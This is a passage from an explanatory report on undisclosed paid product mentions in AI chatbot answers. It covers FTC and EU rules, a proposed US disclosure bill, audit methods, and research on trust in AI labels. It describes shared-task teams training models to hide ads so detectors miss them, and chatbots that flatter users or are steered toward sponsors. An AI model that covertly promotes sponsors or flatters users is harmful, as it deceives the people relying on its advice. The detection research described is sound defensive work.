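Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The hotel mention fits this definition because the traveler takes the recommendation as the chatbot's own judgment and would probably give it less weight if she knew about the payment.

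The FTC wrote to search engines in 2002 and 2013 asking them to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. In 2015 it published a policy statement and a guide for businesses on ads that look like news articles or other surrounding content. Under that guidance a disclosure has to be clear and close to the ad, so a chatbot operator couldn't rely on a line in its terms of service. The closest precedent is the case against LendEDU, a loan comparison website whose operator agreed in 2020 to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had posted fake reviews and sold positions in rankings it presented as objective.

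In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological aims. The commissioners approved it 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The proposal doesn't cover advertising, but it relies on users' expectation of an objective answer, which a hotel's secret payment for a mention would also violate. TechFreedom (2026), a US technology policy group, objected that AI answers are mostly non-commercial speech, whose accuracy the agency has never policed, but accepted that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive.

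### Three sets of EU rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in every case, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they misled anyone. One is using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. Another, which has applied since 2022, is showing search results without disclosing ads or payments for a higher ranking.

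The search rule probably covers the traveler's question, since the directive defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. It fits less well if she asked how to spend a weekend in Lisbon and the hotel appeared in the itinerary. The editorial rule applies only if a chatbot's answer counts as editorial content in the media, which is debatable. Even if neither rule applies, hiding the commercial purpose is a misleading omission when it is likely to change a consumer's decision. The secret payment is therefore very likely illegal in the EU, but a regulator might have more to prove if neither rule applies.

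The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each ad and to state who paid for it and the main reasons the user is seeing it. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and distributes it to the public, as a social network does, so a chatbot's private answer to one person probably falls outside the definition. Search engines that the European Commission designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must keep a public archive of their ads. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million. But an operator that hid the hotel's payment from users would be unlikely to list it in a public archive.

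The AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Operators must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark. (Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the mark.) The chatbot could meet both duties without telling the traveler about the payment. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a poor choice of hotel would rarely cause that much harm.

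### Inquiries and bills in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots at seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. The inquiry was mainly about children, but the agency also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use advertising and disclosures. In October the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), a US privacy group, objected to Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising.

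After OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they would protect users from manipulation (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement that the company will deploy*, 2026). In his letter to OpenAI, which his office also published, he argued that an ad in a personal conversation works differently from one beside search results. None of these steps was a case against an operator for selling a mention.

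Since 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots that advertise a product in conversation to identify the ad and disclose the sponsor. Other states are considering rules for chatbots generally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and advertising restrictions are one of the categories it follows.

The most detailed federal proposal on paid mentions is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Seth Magaziner introduced on August 25. It would apply to consumer chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users. Operators would have to disclose paid mentions, rankings and omissions, even in answers to people who weren't asking about products. The bill also lists system prompts, retrieved documents and fine-tuning data, three of the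 ways described earlier that a payment can affect an answer.

The traveler would see the disclosure without scrolling, and any saved or shared copy of the conversation would include it. She could also ask whether any answer in the session was paid for, and the operator couldn't instruct the chatbot to deny it. If the operator broke these rules, she could sue for her losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

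The bill's definition of a "commercial arrangement" includes any exchange of money or data that influences an answer, regardless of who pays whom. Google pays some publishers when their work contributes to its AI answers, so a literal reading would require a disclosure on those answers too. Users who saw disclosures everywhere would soon stop reading them. The FTC could narrow the definition in the regulations that the bill would direct it to write.

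The press release *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026) cites a study in which almost all AI models favored sponsored flights over cheaper ones. If this is the flight experiment described earlier, "almost all" overstates the result, and the prompts encouraged the models to favor the sponsor.

### Why a paid mention is harder to prove than a banner

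Adalytics could work out which exchange and buying program had handled a banner ad because the ad arrived in the browser with its own code. But a paid mention is ordinary text in the chatbot's answer, with no separate file to save. A screenshot taken by the traveler would show only that the chatbot recommended a hotel.

Because the chatbot's answers vary, an outsider would need many of them, both with and without the payment. If payment raised the hotel's chance of a mention from 10% to 25%, as in the earlier example of tripling a brand's weight, about 100 answers from each version would usually reveal the difference. If it raised the chance from 10% to only 15%, the outsider would need nearly 700 from each. (These numbers assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change.)

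Getting answers from the unpaid version is harder. An outsider could compare the chatbot's answers before and after a suspected deal, or in countries with and without ads. They could also query the underlying model directly, without the app's system prompt. But the operator may have updated the model between the two dates, and the app may search the web when the underlying model doesn't. Testing many hotels also produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 hotels with no deal would appear to have gained or lost mentions by chance.

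Even a clear change doesn't show that anyone paid. The hotel may have received better reviews recently or planted comments on a travel forum. Only the operator's or the hotel's records could show whether there was a payment.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor with access to the operator's systems could do a much better test. It would need:

1. contracts and payment records, to know which brands paid and when;
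2. every version of the system prompt, with dates, and the data used for fine-tuning;
3. logs of the documents that the software gave the model for each answer;
4. a way to run the same question again with the sponsor's influence removed and everything else unchanged.

With the fourth item, the auditor could put a thousand travelers' questions to the chatbot twice, once with the hotel's instruction and once without it. Any consistent difference would come from the instruction. The auditor should also compare the descriptions of other hotels, because counting brand names would miss the kind of underselling seen in the bookshop experiment.

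This kind of test could also check OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It would not catch a deal that the operator left out of its records, but the auditor could reduce that risk by asking large advertisers for their invoices, since both companies record the payment. Magaziner's bill would require operators to keep an up-to-date internal registry of arrangements that influence answers, with no routine outside inspection.

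### Teams that write hidden ads and teams that find them

Without access to the operator's records, software has to judge the text alone. Touché, a series of research competitions on argumentation, tested how well that works in 2025. Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025), in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, describe the two parts of the contest. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering from documents that the software has just looked up.)

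In the first part, teams built systems that received a question, some relevant passages and a product to promote. The systems had to write an answer with the ad "seamlessly woven into the response", as one team put it in *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025). The organizers then ran their own detector on the answers. The best entry escaped detection 27.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a simple baseline that added a sentence beginning "For those interested in". It came from a team at Jadavpur University in India, which describes its method in *IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The team had a language model score several versions of each ad for how noticeable it was, and trained its writing model to prefer the least noticeable.

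In the second part, the teams' detectors sorted 6,748 answers, of which 2,055 contained ads. The best detector, also from Jadavpur, caught 76% of the ads and wrongly flagged about 9% of the answers without ads. The runner-up caught 47% and wrongly flagged about 0.4%. If one answer in 20 contained an ad, the best detector would catch 38 of the 50 ads in 1,000 answers but wrongly flag about 85 ad-free answers, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be false. The runner-up would catch 24 ads and wrongly flag about 3 answers, so it would be less annoying in everyday use.

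Dutta and colleagues had reported nearly perfect detection, with F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00. (F1 combines the share of ads caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Their best score on the organizers' hidden test was 0.77, probably because the hidden answers came from a newer dataset than the one the teams had for training. Ads written to evade a particular detector are even harder to detect. The Carnegie Mellon team's detector caught 66% of the ads by other teams, but 23% of those from the team's own writing system, which the team had tuned to evade it.

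### What happens when the advertising style changes

An advertiser who wants to evade an ad blocker can change the wording of its ads. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained seven detectors on answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, some with ads inserted by language models. They then took 1,904 test answers with ads and had models insert ads for the same products again in four styles, which were either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. The instructions for covert ads banned telltale openings such as "consider" and "for those". They also repeated the test with newer models writing the ads.

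Overt emotional ads were usually the easiest to catch, and covert rational ones, which might mention a product's battery life among other facts, were usually the hardest.

| Detector | How it judges an answer | Original ads caught | Covert rational ads by newer models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, by word | Labels each word, using the whole answer | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, by word | Labels each word, using the whole answer | 98.3% | 90.5% |
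| ModernBERT, by sentence | Looks at pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, by sentence | Looks at pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, by sentence | Looks at pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | Checks which words appear in a sentence | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | Averages the meanings of a sentence's words | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The best detector hardly weakened. On its worst test set, it missed 22 of the 1,904 ads, compared with 3 in the original set, and it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of answers without ads. It was worse at marking exactly which words belonged to the ad, and its F1 score on that task fell from 0.80 for the original ads to 0.69 for the covert rational ones.

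A blocker would probably do worse than this on real paid mentions. The models added each ad to a finished answer, so the detectors may partly have learned to spot the join. There would be no join if an operator influenced the model while it was writing the answer. Heineking and colleagues plan to test that case. They knew of no public collection of real ads from chatbot answers.

A text detector also can't identify which mentions were paid for, because the same sentence can be an ad in one answer and honest advice in another. A chatbot may praise a hotel warmly because its guests do, or it may list five hotels in the same plain style when one of them paid for its place. The detector might flag the unpaid praise and miss the paid listing.

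### What an ad blocker for generated text could do

A browser extension could run a detector on each answer and warn the user, highlight the suspect words or remove them. Teams in Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* classify an answer, locate the ad and rewrite the answer without it. People and a language model judge whether the rewritten answer is fluent, relevant and correct. In the organizers' example, someone asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker. The answer lists three, then adds a few sentences about a cold-brew tea bottle. Deleting those sentences removes the ad.

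The Lisbon hotel would be harder to remove. If the chatbot built the itinerary around the hotel, deleting its name would leave walking directions with no starting point. The extension also couldn't restore a cheaper hotel that the answer left out, or undo a noise warning that the model gave only for competitors. To get an independent answer, it would have to ask another chatbot, which might have its own sponsors.

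An ad blocker should also be fast and private, so it would ideally run on the user's own phone or computer. But Heineking and colleagues point out that not every phone can run the better detectors. The random forest is light enough, but it missed more than half of the covert ads from newer models. Sending every answer to a company's server for checking would avoid the need for a powerful phone, but it would also give the company a record of the user's conversations.

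### What each remedy would catch

| Remedy | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on paid mentions | Mentions that the operator admits to selling | Secret deals |
| Keeping ads out of the answer | Nothing by itself, but it prevents paid mentions if the operator complies | Breaches of the rule |
| Outside tests with repeated questions | Large, lasting changes in how often a brand appears | Small or personalized changes, and whether anyone paid |
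| Audits with access to records | Paid instructions, documents and training data, and slanted treatment of competitors | Deals kept off the books, and operators nobody audits |
| Detection software | Text that reads like an ad, including some planted recommendations | Plainly worded paid mentions, and omissions |
| Asking the chatbot for a comparison table | Sponsored products that do worse on facts such as price | Slanted judgments of quality, and options left out |

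Labels are the cheapest remedy, and the law already requires them in most cases, but "Sponsored" labels did little to reduce persuasion in the bookshop experiment. Keeping ads in a separate card protects the advice. It is also easier to audit, because any sponsor influence on the answer breaks the rule, whereas auditing labels means deciding whether each one was prominent enough.

Both remedies depend on the operator's honesty, so regulators need a way to inspect records. They could start with the largest chatbots, whose operators have the most to lose. Small apps built on rented models have less to lose by hiding ads and are less likely to face an audit. Software on the user's side may be the only check on those apps, though it will sometimes flag honest advice.

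These remedies largely miss planted recommendations. A hotel that posts fake praise on a forum breaks consumer law in both the US and the EU, but if a chatbot repeats the praise, its operator has received no payment to disclose, and there is no contract for an auditor to find.

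## Whether trust in the web is falling, and why

People who learn that a chatbot's hotel advice may be paid for, or that a forum comment may be planted, might start to doubt everything online. It is hard to tell whether many have, partly because surveys use "trust" for several beliefs. The word can mean believing that a page is accurate, that a person wrote it, that its author has no hidden interest, or only that it is good enough to act on. A reader can be certain a human wrote a column and still think it is biased, or know that a chatbot is a machine and follow its advice anyway.

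Gallup asks Americans whether newspapers, television and radio report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". Pew asks how much they trust the information they get from national news organizations. In September 2026, 33% of Americans chose one of the two most trusting answers in Gallup's survey, and 62% did in Pew's. Because the questions differ, results from different surveys can't be compared directly, and only changes within the same survey over time are informative.

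### What repeated surveys show

The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* with Gallup figures from two Gallup reports, *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* and *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*, and, for 2026, from Fischer (2026), *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*. Pew's wording has changed slightly over the years.

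| Year | Mass media (Gallup) | National news (Pew) | Local news (Pew) | Social media sites (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32% | 76% | 82% | 34% |
| 2021 | 36% | 58% | 75% | 27% |
| 2022 | 34% | 61% | 71% | 33% |
| 2024 | 31% | 59% | 74% | 37% |
| 2025 (September) | 28% | 56% | 70% | 37% |
| 2026 | 33% | 62% | 75% | 38% |

Chatbots can't have caused the declines in trust recorded up to 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, after the year's surveys. By then, trust in national news was already 15 points lower than in 2016, having dropped from 75% in July 2019 to 58% in June 2021. Gallup found that between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the media in the 1970s, and 53% did in 1997.

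All four figures for 2026 are within five points of those for 2022, and three are higher. Trust dipped in between but recovered in 2026, while the share of machine-written pages kept growing. If AI text were the main cause of the dip, trust should have kept falling.

Politics explains the sudden changes better. In Gallup's survey, Republicans' trust in the media rose from 8% to 22% between 2025 and 2026, while Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50%. In Pew's, Democrats' trust in national news fell from 81% to 69% between March and September 2025. Americans have also lost confidence in other institutions. Saad (2026) reports in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years running. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), fewer than half of adults trusted information from government agencies.

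The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford asks people in dozens of countries whether they trust most news most of the time. The average share who said they did was 38% in 2020, rose to 44% during the pandemic in 2021, fell to 42% in 2022 and was 40% each year from 2023 to 2025. Trust fell slightly after ChatGPT's release, but it was already falling before then.

These surveys could still miss a loss of trust in the open web. Gallup and Pew ask about news organizations, and Pew also asks about social media sites, but neither covers the small business sites and how-to pages where machine text is most common. Most adults in Dolezal and colleagues' survey thought AI text makes false information more common, but a single survey can't show whether people trust web pages less than they used to. Trust in news might also have recovered further without AI.

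### Telling readers that AI wrote a text

Experiments can isolate causes that surveys can't. In a British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), some readers of an article about universal basic income saw a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note made readers less confident that the article was accurate, but it had little effect on their interest in the subject, support for the policy or worry about misinformation.

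Such an experiment can't separate a dislike of machine writing from a dislike of the label. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the source and the label independently, so some readers saw human text labeled as AI and others saw AI text labeled as human. Readers trusted AI text with a human label most and human text with an AI label least. They apparently distrusted the idea of AI authorship but liked the AI's writing. On the study's trust scale, the AI label lowered a text's score by about 0.15 points, whereas text written by a language model scored about 0.22 points higher than human text.

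In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), readers trusted fake news articles written by language models about as much as those written by people, except that they trusted the AI versions more when the articles opposed vaccines. If readers can't recognize machine text, its spread can lower their trust only indirectly, when they later notice mistakes or come to suspect that anything might be machine-made.

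*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found a hint of that suspicion. Among the 415 participants who remembered their label correctly, comments labeled as human scored 3.69 for trust, comments labeled as AI scored 2.88 and comments with no label scored 2.71. The difference between the last two wasn't significant. People may now treat an unlabeled comment as if a machine might have written it, or they may give a low score to any anonymous comment. Without the same test from before ChatGPT, there is no way to tell which.

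Readers also react to what they think a label means. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how to credit AI content in social feeds, reviews the earlier research. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. Altay and Gilardi found that readers doubted AI-labeled headlines because they assumed a machine had done everything. Li and Lu found that readers accepted AI-generated news images more readily when the outlet said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. A publisher that labels an article it only tidied with a chatbot therefore loses much of the trust it would lose if AI had written the whole thing.

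### Warnings and ads in chatbots

AI labels have less effect on chatbots, because users already know they are talking to a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. Nearly 98% of the labeled group remembered the label, and they didn't find the chatbot any colder or more manipulative. The paper also found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion.

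*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested chatbots that flattered people who were discussing a real personal dilemma. Telling users only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. A warning about flattery lowered their trust in its morality by 0.18 standard deviations, which would move a typical user to about the 43rd percentile of those who saw no warning. It also made them slightly less likely to say they would return. But the warnings did little to stop people from following the advice, so a survey question about trust would have overstated how much their reliance on the chatbot changed.

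Ads are a stronger test because they give users a reason to doubt the chatbot's motives. When Tang and colleagues disclosed that their chatbot had worked ads into its replies, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. Similarly, some people in the bookshop experiment gave up their book when they learned about the sponsors. Users can't lose trust over ads they don't know about, so an operator that hides ads may see no damage until someone exposes the ads.

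OpenAI announced on March 26, 2026, about six weeks after it began testing ads in ChatGPT, that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' result, since ChatGPT's ads sit in labeled cards below the answer. But OpenAI published no figures, didn't define the metrics or say how many users they covered, and didn't say whether it had compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. Its updates to the announcement in May and August add no data.

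The missing definition matters because a trust metric can rise while trust falls. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 users trust the chatbot before the ads arrive. The ads make 30 of them lose trust, and 60 users who already distrusted it leave for a rival. Of the 940 who remain, 670 trust it, or 71%, up from 70%. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to show ads to a random group, compare it with a group that sees none, keep counting the people who leave and follow both groups for longer than six weeks. It has enough users to detect a very small difference.

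### What people do

How much people use a source doesn't always match how much they trust it. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news there, up from 9% in 2020. Trust in information from social media sites rose much less, and even among people under 30, only about half have at least some trust in it. People may go to TikTok for entertainment and come across news there.

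The share of Americans who follow the news all or most of the time also fell, from 51% in 2016 to 36% in August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to*. Distrust may be one cause, though people also stop following the news because it depresses or bores them. Few people have turned to chatbots for political information instead. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults used them for that purpose. The other 92% don't necessarily distrust chatbots, since many of them may not have looked for election information at all.

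Some people add the word "Reddit" to a search because they want to hear from other users instead of from sites that earn a commission. They seem to have lost trust in the pages Google ranks, but not in Google's ability to find a forum thread or in the strangers who post there. Trust in those strangers attracts marketers who plant comments. Checking sources is an equally ambiguous sign of distrust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), a study of 40 readers, found that people looked up an article's sources mainly because the topic interested them. Trust mattered most when they decided whether to subscribe.

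The best evidence on paying for sources comes from a field experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026) gave 17,199 readers one of two picture quizzes. One group had to spot AI-generated images among real photographs, and the other had to say where photographs were taken. Participants in the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

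The AI quiz made people much more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every outlet, including the newspaper that ran it. Yet over the next three days they visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the other group. After five months, roughly 2.9% of subscribers who took the quiz had canceled, compared with about 4.1% of subscribers in the other group. The researchers, one of whom works for the newspaper, value the extra subscriptions at €456,000 a year.

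They explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet makes some errors. Suppose the newspaper's error is 1 and a social feed's is 3. AI fakes add 1 to the feed's error but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because its staff check pictures. Readers now have reason to trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 2 to 2.5. If the newspaper were no better than the feed at catching fakes, both errors would rise by 1 and its advantage would stay at 2.

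Visits rose among people who already read the newspaper heavily, but not among light readers. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, who already trusted the newspaper almost completely, and the newspaper itself had just shown them how hard fakes are to spot. The quiz was also a single mild reminder. A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no lasting increase in worry, although the difference in subscriptions had built up over the months after the quiz. The experiment gives little evidence about how people would respond to a site they had never heard of.

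### When suspicion is reasonable

People who can't tell AI images from photographs have good reason to be more careful with pictures. Readers have reason to be careful with recommendations too, since few participants in the bookshop experiment noticed that the chatbot was steering them. On this view, some loss of trust is a sensible correction, and continued high trust would be more worrying while readers are this easy to fool.

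Suspicion helps readers only if they direct more of it at unreliable sources. Suppose 80 of 100 pages are accurate and a reader believes 90% of what she reads, whether or not it is accurate. She believes 72 accurate pages and 18 inaccurate ones. If she becomes equally suspicious of everything and believes only 60%, she believes 48 accurate pages and 12 inaccurate ones. She avoids 6 errors but rejects 24 more accurate pages, so most of the lost trust falls on honest publishers, because they publish most of the pages.

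The quiz lowered the German readers' trust in the newspaper and in TikTok by almost the same amount, 0.019 and 0.020 points on a scale from 0 to 3, although they had rated the newspaper about 2.9 and TikTok about 0.25. Their behaviour was more selective, since they went back to the newspaper they knew.

*Echoes of Doubt*, a study of teaching people to recognize AI-made disinformation, points out that people encounter false information online less often than commonly assumed, and that heightened worry about it may reduce political participation and trust in democratic institutions. General warnings could therefore do harm even where the threat is real. They probably do little harm to large newspapers, because readers can return to a name they recognize. A careful writer's new blog lacks that recognition, and to a suspicious reader it looks much like the machine-written sites around it.
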